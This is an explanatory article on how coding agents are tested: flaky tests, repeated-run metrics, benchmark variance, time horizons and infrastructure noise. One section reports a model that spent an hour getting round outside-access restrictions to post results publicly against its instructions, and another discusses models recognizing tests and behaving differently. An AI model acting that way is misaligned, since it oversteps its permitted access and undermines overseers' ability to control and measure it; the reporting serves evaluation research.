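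In a trial on ten commercial projects at six companies, testers who used pairwise arrays found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as colleagues who chose their tests by hand, and 13% more in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the trial and co-wrote *Combinatorial Software Testing*, headed a company that sells a pairwise testing tool.

These results come from ordinary software, where the right combination usually triggers the fault every time. A coding agent may fail under that combination only occasionally, so running each test once isn't enough. If the combination makes the agent crash in one run out of five, the tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Six tests then take 84 runs, far fewer than the 1,024 needed to run every combination once.

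Some combinations can't exist, such as Windows with a program that only macOS has. Serra and colleagues show how to leave these out, but this makes finding the smallest possible array much harder. More fundamentally, a covering array includes only the settings the tester has thought of. Before March 2026, few testers would have listed "the session has been idle for more than an hour" among the ten.

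### What code coverage leaves unmeasured

Developers often use code coverage, the share of a program that runs during its tests, to judge whether they have tested enough. Statement coverage counts the instructions that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, such as the "yes" and "no" of an `if`. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei mention in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations* that developers may keep testing until coverage reaches a desired level.

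Coverage is useful because a test can't find a fault in code that never runs. But full coverage doesn't mean that the tests tried every combination of decisions. Consider two lines from a faulty agent program:

```
if resumed: history = []
if long_session: summary = history[0]
```

Suppose one line of a program mistakenly empties the history when a session resumes. A later line takes the first entry of the history when the session is long, and crashes if there isn't one. Two tests, one with a short resumed session and one with a long new session, together run both lines and every branch, and both pass. The program crashes only in a long resumed session. If a program makes ten such decisions in a row, two tests can cover all 20 branches while following only two of the 1,024 possible paths.

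Many conditions don't appear as decisions in the code. A line of code that opens `data.csv` counts as covered after it has run once on a Mac, but it fails on a Linux server where the file is called `Data.csv`. Full coverage of Codex's deletion code would also have missed the library-path bug.

Code coverage is even less informative about the language model. A single call covers the instruction in the agent program that sends the prompt to the server, whether the prompt is one sentence or what remains of a three-hour session. The model's behaviour depends on the prompt's text and billions of weights, which coverage tools can't count as branches.

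### What flaky tests reveal about conditions

Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on unchanged code, are the form of condition-dependent failure that programmers have studied longest. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) was the first extensive study of them. It examined 201 fixes for flaky tests in 51 Apache Software Foundation projects and identified the cause in 161.

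The most common cause, in 45% of these, was that the test started work in the background and didn't wait properly for the result. One test for the database HBase paused for a fixed two seconds, like the web-server test in the previous section. The developers later changed it to wait for the server's response. Another 20% had other problems with tasks that run at the same time.

In 12% of cases, the result depended on the order of the tests. Suppose test A creates a file that test B needs. If the suite always runs A first, B passes every time, and repeating the suite will never reveal the problem. But if a coding agent runs only B after an edit, B fails, and the agent may attribute the failure to the edit. This cause is much more common in some languages. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) cites a study of Python projects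 that attributed 59% of flaky tests to order and concluded that just rerunning tests is not an effective way to find the flaky ones.

*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of the research, lists several causes of flaky tests that also affect coding agents, including the network, the hardware and the platform.

#### How much the platform matters

Luo and colleagues found that 96% of flaky tests could fail on any operating system or hardware, and advised researchers with limited resources to give platforms a lower priority. A more recent experiment seems to conflict with this. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) ran the tests of 116 popular JavaScript projects ten times in each of nine environments, which combined three operating systems with three versions of Node.js, the program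 that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 65 projects, some failure depended on the operating system, the Node.js version or the browser, and only five had flaky tests with other causes.

The two studies counted different things. Luo and colleagues started from fixes whose descriptions contained "flak" or "intermit", so they mostly found tests that a developer had seen both pass and fail on one system. A test that always fails on Windows and always passes on Linux looks stable to anyone who uses only one of them. Hashemi and colleagues looked for such differences between systems, and also included 39 projects in which the failure came from the project's setup or its packages. They counted projects rather than tests, so one failing test was enough to put a project among the 65.

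The JavaScript result is more relevant to testing coding agents. In 77% of the affected projects, the failure appeared on the first run after the environment changed, so a single run on a second operating system can reveal more than many repeats on the original one.

The same test can behave differently in different projects. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) examined 649 projects of OpenStack, a collection of cloud software, and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. The main causes were timing conflicts on the test systems, inconsistent build settings and mismatched versions of dependencies.

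#### When developers rerun a failure until it passes

Teams often deal with flaky tests by rerunning them, which can hide real faults. When Luo and colleagues wrote, Google reran a failing test ten times and labelled it flaky if it passed once. If a real bug makes a test fail 90% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in ten reruns is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so the test will usually be labelled flaky. If the bug makes the test fail only 30% of the time, it will almost always be labelled flaky.

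A flaky result can point to a bug in the program. In 24% of the cases that Luo and colleagues studied, developers changed the program itself and not only its test, and nearly all of these changes fixed a bug. A team that dismisses intermittent failures as noise may therefore miss a bug that appears only under some conditions.

### Clean containers, short sessions and final scores

Benchmarks for coding agents keep most conditions fixed so that scores are easier to compare. In Nguyen's setup, for example, every run starts in a new container with no network access, two processor cores and 10 GiB of memory. However many tasks such a benchmark has, the agent never encounters an unreachable package registry, a start-up script that interferes with its commands, or files left over from earlier work.

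Test environments for ordinary software have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* reports a 2026 survey in which 97% of respondents had seen production failures that their staging environments (copies of production used to test changes) could not reliably catch. These included network problems, different resource limits and settings that no longer matched. LocalStack, which commissioned the survey, sells software for testing cloud applications, so it benefits from such results.

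Many benchmarks also end after one task. An agent that fixes a bug in 20 minutes never reaches its first compaction or resumes an idle session. Running ten tasks in ten new sessions is a different test from running the same ten in one session.

Benchmarks usually check only the finished code, so errors that the agent repairs barely affect the score. Suppose a fault introduces an error into 10% of runs and the agent repairs nine out of ten of these errors. The success rate falls by at most one point, say from 80% to 79%, and detecting that drop would take more than 25,000 independent runs with the fault and as many without it. If the error almost never occurred before the fault, a developer who searched the trajectories for it would have a 95% chance of finding it in 29 runs with the fault.

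A score can also hide a difference that affects nearly every prompt. In Nguyen's first local setup, the model server's name happened to contain "gemma4", which made the agent program label command results differently from the official system. The agent solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two local runs, and 4 and 4 in the official environment, so the scores gave no sign that the prompts differed. With only 24 tasks, they could not have distinguished a harmless difference from a serious one. This difference may have been harmless, since a later experiment with 4,620 runs tested four such changes to the prompt and detected no effect on the success rate, though it could not exclude a drop of a few points.

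Developers also rely on their own staff to notice what benchmarks miss. This works poorly if employees use a different version than customers do, or if they all have similar machines. An experiment that ran only inside Anthropic made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce, and OpenAI's debug builds did not contain the library-path bug. A thousand employees with the same laptop and settings may find many faults in daily use, but they are little more likely than a single user to find a fault that depends on the machine.

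### Failures that appeared only in OpenAI's internal use

Even careful tests can miss failures that appear once a model works for longer than the tests last. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access. They saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

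In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark with instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

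The formula for rare failures helps explain why persistence matters. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after three attempts gets through about 3% of the time, and one that makes a hundred attempts gets through about 63% of the time. The restriction is equally strong in both cases, so a test with a less persistent model or a short time limit would make the restriction look much safer than it is. Real attempts are not independent, because a model can learn from each one, which probably makes the difference larger.

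OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, which fits the studies of compaction and long sessions described earlier. A sequence of steps could also lead to something the user would not have approved even though each step looked acceptable on its own, so a test that checks one action at a time would miss the problem.

OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It reports that better results on these evaluations went along with safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures. It also replayed a small set of the original situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. A replay is an imperfect test because the model may not repeat the same action, and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments exactly.

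After restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks before it published the post. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs this covers, so nobody outside the company can use the 3/n rule to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model might also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. A project with no history, an artificial file name or an unusually tidy task description could reveal the test. OpenAI's post attributes the failures its evaluations missed to the length of the runs and the persistence of the model, and doesn't mention that the model might have recognized the tests.

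If recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour, being in a test is itself a condition that affects failure. This condition is present in every evaluation run and never in actual use, so the measured failure rate is off by the full difference between the two rates. Suppose a model skips a required check in 5% of ordinary sessions but never when it recognizes a test. Ten thousand test runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03%, while the rate in ordinary sessions would still be 5%. A developer can estimate the effect by giving the model the same tasks with and without the signs of a test. This takes as many runs as any other comparison of failure rates, and it can miss signs the developer didn't think to remove. A mention of a test in the model's reasoning is some evidence of recognition, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

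## Measuring the same task many times

A benchmark that gives an agent one attempt at each task shows how many tasks the agent solved, but not which of them it would solve again. To find that out, a tester has to repeat the tasks. Repeats on a single operating system might still not reveal a failure like agent B's in the first section.

### Scoring repeated runs

Pass@1 measures success on a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is useful when results are easy to check, so that a developer can, for example, run ten attempts and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is useful for an agent that works unattended, such as one that updates a project's libraries every night.

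Chen and colleagues used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models that write code. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking with a user.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The ten runs form 45 pairs, and both runs succeed in 28 of them, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Both runs fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%. Squaring the success rate of 80% would give 64% for pass^2. This shortcut is slightly too high on average, because chance errors in the success rate don't cancel out when the tester squares it.

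### Two agents that both average 90%

Suppose agent X has a 90% chance of solving every task. Agent Y always solves half of the tasks and has an 80% chance of solving each of the others. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but their results differ more and more as the number of attempts grows:

| All of these attempts succeed | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% |
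| 8 | 43% | 58% |

The last row comes from 0.9^8 = 0.43 for X and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^8 = 0.58 for Y.

If p is an agent's chance of solving a particular task, pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks and pass^k is the average of p^k. Pass@1 alone does not determine pass^8, because different sets of chances can have the same average. If pass@1 is 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43%, when every task has the same chance, to 90%, when the agent always solves nine tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest. The difference matters to users, who can learn which tasks to check if an agent always fails on the same ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score consistency separately from accuracy.

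An agent's score can also stay stable while the tasks it solves change considerably from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early paper on coding agents, reports six runs of an agent with GPT-4 on a set of real software issues. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues in each run, but it solved 32.7% at least once across the six runs. Each run's score therefore reflects only about half of the issues the agent was able to solve.

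### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* is a large study of this variation. Three researchers at KTH in Stockholm used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects that uses automated tests to check the agent's repair. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two agent programs, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at both the model's recommended temperature and temperature 0. Running each of these 12 set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

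The table shows the average score and the standard deviation between the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Agent program | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
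| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up, so an apparent improvement of two or three points in a single run can be chance. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points in only three of the six set-ups, although the study's summary reports standard deviations above 1.5 points. Even so, temperature 0 never reduced the variation, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points or more in both programs.

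These deviations are smaller than the standard error given by the formula in the previous section. For a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the formula gives 2.1 points, while DeepSWE-preview's scores varied by 1.5 points. The formula gives a larger figure because it includes the chance involved in selecting the benchmark's tasks, and repeated runs use the same tasks.

Repeated attempts show how much the tasks differed in difficulty. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). If every task had had the same 34.4% chance, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, solving 76.2% of tasks at least once and 49.1% all five times. Even so, about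 a seventh of all tasks were solved on an average attempt but failed on at least one of the other four.

#### Where the runs separate

Two runs typically first differed within the first 1% of the trajectory. In the earlier Django example, the runs first differed when one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first run then assumed the relevant code was in one particular file and searched only there. It put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second run searched the whole folder, looked at more of the code and solved the task.

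The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more because an early difference can affect more later steps, but their experiment doesn't test this directly. Neither agent program shortened or summarized the history, so the results also leave out any variation that such compaction adds.

#### How many runs to make

The study advises developers to estimate pass@1 from several runs of the whole benchmark, to calculate in advance how many runs they need, and to report pass@k and pass^k as well. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs for each agent is

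n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)².

With the study's median deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs of 500 tasks produce 4,500 trajectories per agent, which few academic groups can afford for every comparison. The calculation also treats the tasks as fixed, so it can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but the other agent could still be better on a different set.

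#### Flaws in the benchmark, and a newer repetition

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing since then. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark flawed in September. Tests that accept some correct solutions but reject others may have added to the measured variation, because the result depends on which solution the agent happens to write.

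Newer repeated runs on other tasks show a similar pattern. The runs of Nguyen's small agent, described in the previous section, give a pass@8 of 35% and a pass^8 of 8%. In a separate experiment with a larger model, six versions of an agent each solved between 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks, and Nguyen detected no difference between any two versions. But 25 tasks were solved by only some of the versions, and there were too few runs to tell how much of this disagreement was chance.

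### Chance, unclear instructions and changing plans

Repeated runs show that results vary, but not why. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software, and reports a task on which the same agent scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another. The test system restored the same starting state before each run, and the paper concludes that the environment can't explain the difference. That conclusion is too strong, because an identical starting state doesn't guarantee that the software responds at the same speed during each run.

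*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate desktop programs and websites through the screen, using a benchmark called OSWorld. One strong agent, based on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) but about 36% in all ten (pass^10). The researchers changed one thing at a time to test three possible causes of this gap: chance, ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plans.

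Three smaller models were run at temperature 0 with batch-invariant kernels to remove chance from their output. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. For all three models, pass^3 was still lower than the average success rate on a single attempt. Each model should have given the same reply to the same input, so the remaining variation probably came from the computer it was operating. For example, if a window opens slightly later in one run, the agent receives a different screenshot.

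The other experiments used stronger models. The table shows pass^3 for each change.

| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic differences in the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once more | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

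Clearer instructions helped all three models. The researchers used the grading program to help write them, so the instructions described more precisely what the grader would accept. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing the test better rather than from being told more clearly what a user wants. A simulated user who explained what was wrong after each failed attempt helped even more. With up to five retries, Kimi's pass^3 was 63.4% with these explanations and 49.6% when the model was told only that it had failed.

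Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects their method for summarizing runs couldn't capture. They also gave this method the outcomes of the earlier runs, which a user doesn't always know.

These experiments don't show how much of the unreliability comes from each cause, such as 30% from chance and 50% from ambiguity. The causes interact. An unclear instruction leaves room for several plans, and a random token can decide which one the agent follows.

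The result about instructions probably carries over best to coding. An issue that says "show an error for invalid dates" doesn't specify the wording or type of error, but a hidden test may require a particular one. An agent that chooses at random would then pass only some of the time, and better programming skill wouldn't help. Coding agents also encounter harmless variation, such as different timings and temporary file names in command output. The effects may be quite different in size, since most coding agents work with text rather than screenshots and can run tests to check their plans.

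### Task length and the half-life model

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to fail, so reliability also depends on task length. METR, a non-profit research organization, measures task length by how long a skilled human needs to complete the task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve reaches 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it reaches 80%.

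Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple explanation for the shape of this curve. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/H).

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. The model fits the idea that a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Setting P to 0.8 gives t/H = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for this agent. Its 99% horizon would be less than one minute.

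METR's figures mostly show a larger gap between the two horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon | Ratio of METR's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old task suite | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data. The result for Opus 4.5 is much further off, since with a constant failure rate the model would have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate would make them only about three times shorter.

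The figures for strong models are very uncertain. On the old suite, METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR (2026) then enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and put the horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had times measured from human attempts, and METR estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

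In the newer data, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also appears larger than a constant failure rate predicts. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's type of curve to 20 models on the enlarged suite. For 19 of them, the fitted 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. On the old suite, the ratio was above a quarter for 15 of 32 models, including GPT-5 at about 0.29.

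METR published another update on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make strong models' 50% horizons easier to locate. Very high reliability is harder to measure because, as METR notes, a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

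Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis in which the failure rate can change during a task, and in which it falls for every model. In the typical fit, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is fairly close to METR's original figures. But Ord was still puzzled by the unusually large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons, because the fit for that model resembled those for other models.

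### What differing difficulty does to the curve

The failure rate can appear to fall even if it stays constant within every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. When tasks are 38 minutes long, the agent completes 96% of the easy ones and 64% of the hard ones, which averages 80%. At 2.6 hours it completes 84% and 16%, which averages 50%. The 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon, even though each kind of task has a constant failure rate. At 2.6 hours the agent already fails most hard tasks, so lengthening the tasks further adds failures slowly, and mainly among the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

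METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If difficulty depended only on length, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3 to 7% of the time. So even when a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, a user can't assume that it has an even chance on a particular two-hour task, or that a few retries will usually solve it.

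The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If an agent's success rate passes 80% in this range, a change of a few percentage points in that rate could move its 80% horizon by many minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of the range, which may explain part of its unusual ratio.

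Repeated runs can help distinguish a failure rate that changes during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to solve a one-hour task twice in a row as to solve a two-hour task of the same kind once. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks if the mix is the same at every length. In the example above, the agent would solve 1.3-hour tasks twice in a row 50% of the time, the same rate at which it solves 2.6-hour tasks once. If the tasks it solves once at that rate are less than twice as long as those it solves twice in a row, the failure rate rises during a task, and if they are more than twice as long, it falls.

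Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models on the old suite, the results suggested a rising rate. The evidence for a rising rate was weaker on the enlarged suite. Three of five strong models showed one in runs from different batches, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks with human-measured times.

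A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate as an agent works, or that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time they take humans. METR's data can't separate these explanations because METR never tests the same task at several lengths. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though the author checked the results.

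For a user who needs an agent to succeed every time, the task length at which several runs all succeed may be more useful than either horizon. Merlet Echavarría (2026), cited by Zhao, found that four runs all succeed half the time at a task length about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. An agent with a four-hour horizon would then have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on a task that takes a human about 1 hour 40 minutes. Under a constant failure rate, that length would be one hour.

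## How the test machine and the agent program change the score

Repeated runs on one machine with one agent program show how much the score varies by chance, but not what it would be on another machine or with another program. Leaderboards nevertheless rank agents that ran in different set-ups, often when their scores are only a few points apart.

### Anthropic's memory experiment

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which an agent uses a container's command line to complete tasks such as compiling a large program. When Anthropic ran version 2.0 on its own machines, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to a difference in how the two test systems enforced the same resource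 limits.

Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and stops the container if its memory use reaches a separate kill limit. Anthropic's system set both to the amount Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so a run failed if its container exceeded that amount even briefly. The leaderboard's test system let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

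In a made-up example, the benchmark recommends 2 GiB for a task:

| What the agent does | Peak memory | Kill limit of 2 GiB | Kill limit of 6 GiB | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a short program | 1 GiB | Finishes | Finishes | Finishes |
| Runs a test that briefly needs more | 3 GiB | Killed | Finishes | Finishes |
| Installs large libraries | 8 GiB | Killed | Killed | Finishes |

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, agent program and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The table shows three of them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

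| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by an amount small enough to be chance. Anthropic says its data showed that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. If the crashed runs had the usual 55% chance of success, preventing the crashes would have added 3.7 × 0.55, or about 2.0 points, which is close to the rise Anthropic measured.

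Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer ended in an error had succeeded, the drop in errors would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Most of the rest probably came from runs in which the agent could now use a solution that needs a lot of memory.

In the task `bn-fit-modify`, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of Python data science libraries. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which takes far less memory. Which approach succeeds therefore depends on the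 memory limit, and changing the limit alone could make two models swap places on this task.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount of memory and the kill limit for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes, but narrow enough that scores at the two settings differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. A spike could still end a run on a crowded machine, because a container can exceed its guaranteed memory only while other containers leave some free.

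#### How far the result carries

Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times at each of several memory settings. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. These tasks need less memory, so a smaller effect is plausible.

The SWE-bench difference could also be due to chance, since Anthropic doesn't report a significance test for it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the scores of identical runs on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Anthropic's runs varied as much per task, the standard error of its difference would be about 1 point. The score rose steadily across settings, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

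The Terminal-Bench effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models, and it does not name the main model or give absolute scores in the text.

The evidence that pass rates vary with the time of day is only anecdotal. Anthropic noticed the variation and suspects that the model's servers responded more slowly at busy times. This explanation is reasonable, because a slow server leaves an agent fewer steps before a time limit, but the company did not measure the effect. It suggests running public benchmarks at several times and on several days, and advises readers to distrust leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and matched.

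### What Terminal-Bench changed

Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with far more resources than needed and then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, but they don't give the rates. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs. Even on a machine with ample resources, some other limit can therefore affect one model much more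 than another.

The new version also has different tasks. The maintainers removed eight, including two that every current model family solved in all five attempts and two that models refused. They fixed another 19 that were unreliable or badly specified. Because the tasks and the resources changed together, comparing a model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't isolate the effect of the new resources.

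The maintainers now treat a change in resources as a change in the test. If the first digit of the version number goes up, testers have to run their agents again. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the old results, and if the third changes, they can keep their scores.

This is good evidence that the maintainers took Anthropic's result seriously, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, also ran the calibration for Terminal-Bench. A drawback of the new settings is that if memory never affects the score, the benchmark no longer measures how well an agent works on a machine with little memory, which may be the kind its user has.

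### Scores from different machines

Published comparisons often combine scores from different machines. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 32 processors and 48 GB of memory per container. Poolside used 2 processors and 8 GB for its other three coding benchmarks. It compared its results with scores that other developers had published for their own models. Poolside's larger model scored 45.8% on Terminal-Bench, 4.8 points more than GLM-4.7, but Anthropic's experiment shows that resources alone can change a score by 6 points.

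Poolside knew of this problem and cited Anthropic's study. It used competitors' published scores so that its own set-up would not put them at a disadvantage, and it averaged its own models' scores over four runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove the effect of a difference between machines, because that difference affects all four runs alike.

Parts of a machine other than memory also matter. *Position* (2026) cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21, in which the containers' resources and how the test system scheduled its work changed the pass rate, even though the model and agent program stayed the same.

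The number of processors a program detects can matter as much as the number it may use. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up 32 scientific programs. One agent rewrote a fluid simulation to run on several processors at once. The task allowed the program four processors, but its default settings were based on all 192 in the host machine. The simulation took 11 minutes with these settings and 1.5 seconds with four threads.

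The test machine can also change the grade of finished code. Liu and colleagues graded 173 finished programs twice more, without running any model. Ten passed the correctness checks on one occasion and failed on the other. Seven of these had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and three failed to run on one of the two occasions. Some of the variation was deliberate, because many tasks use new inputs each time. Regrading moved an agent's score by about 1.5 points.

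### The same model in different agent programs

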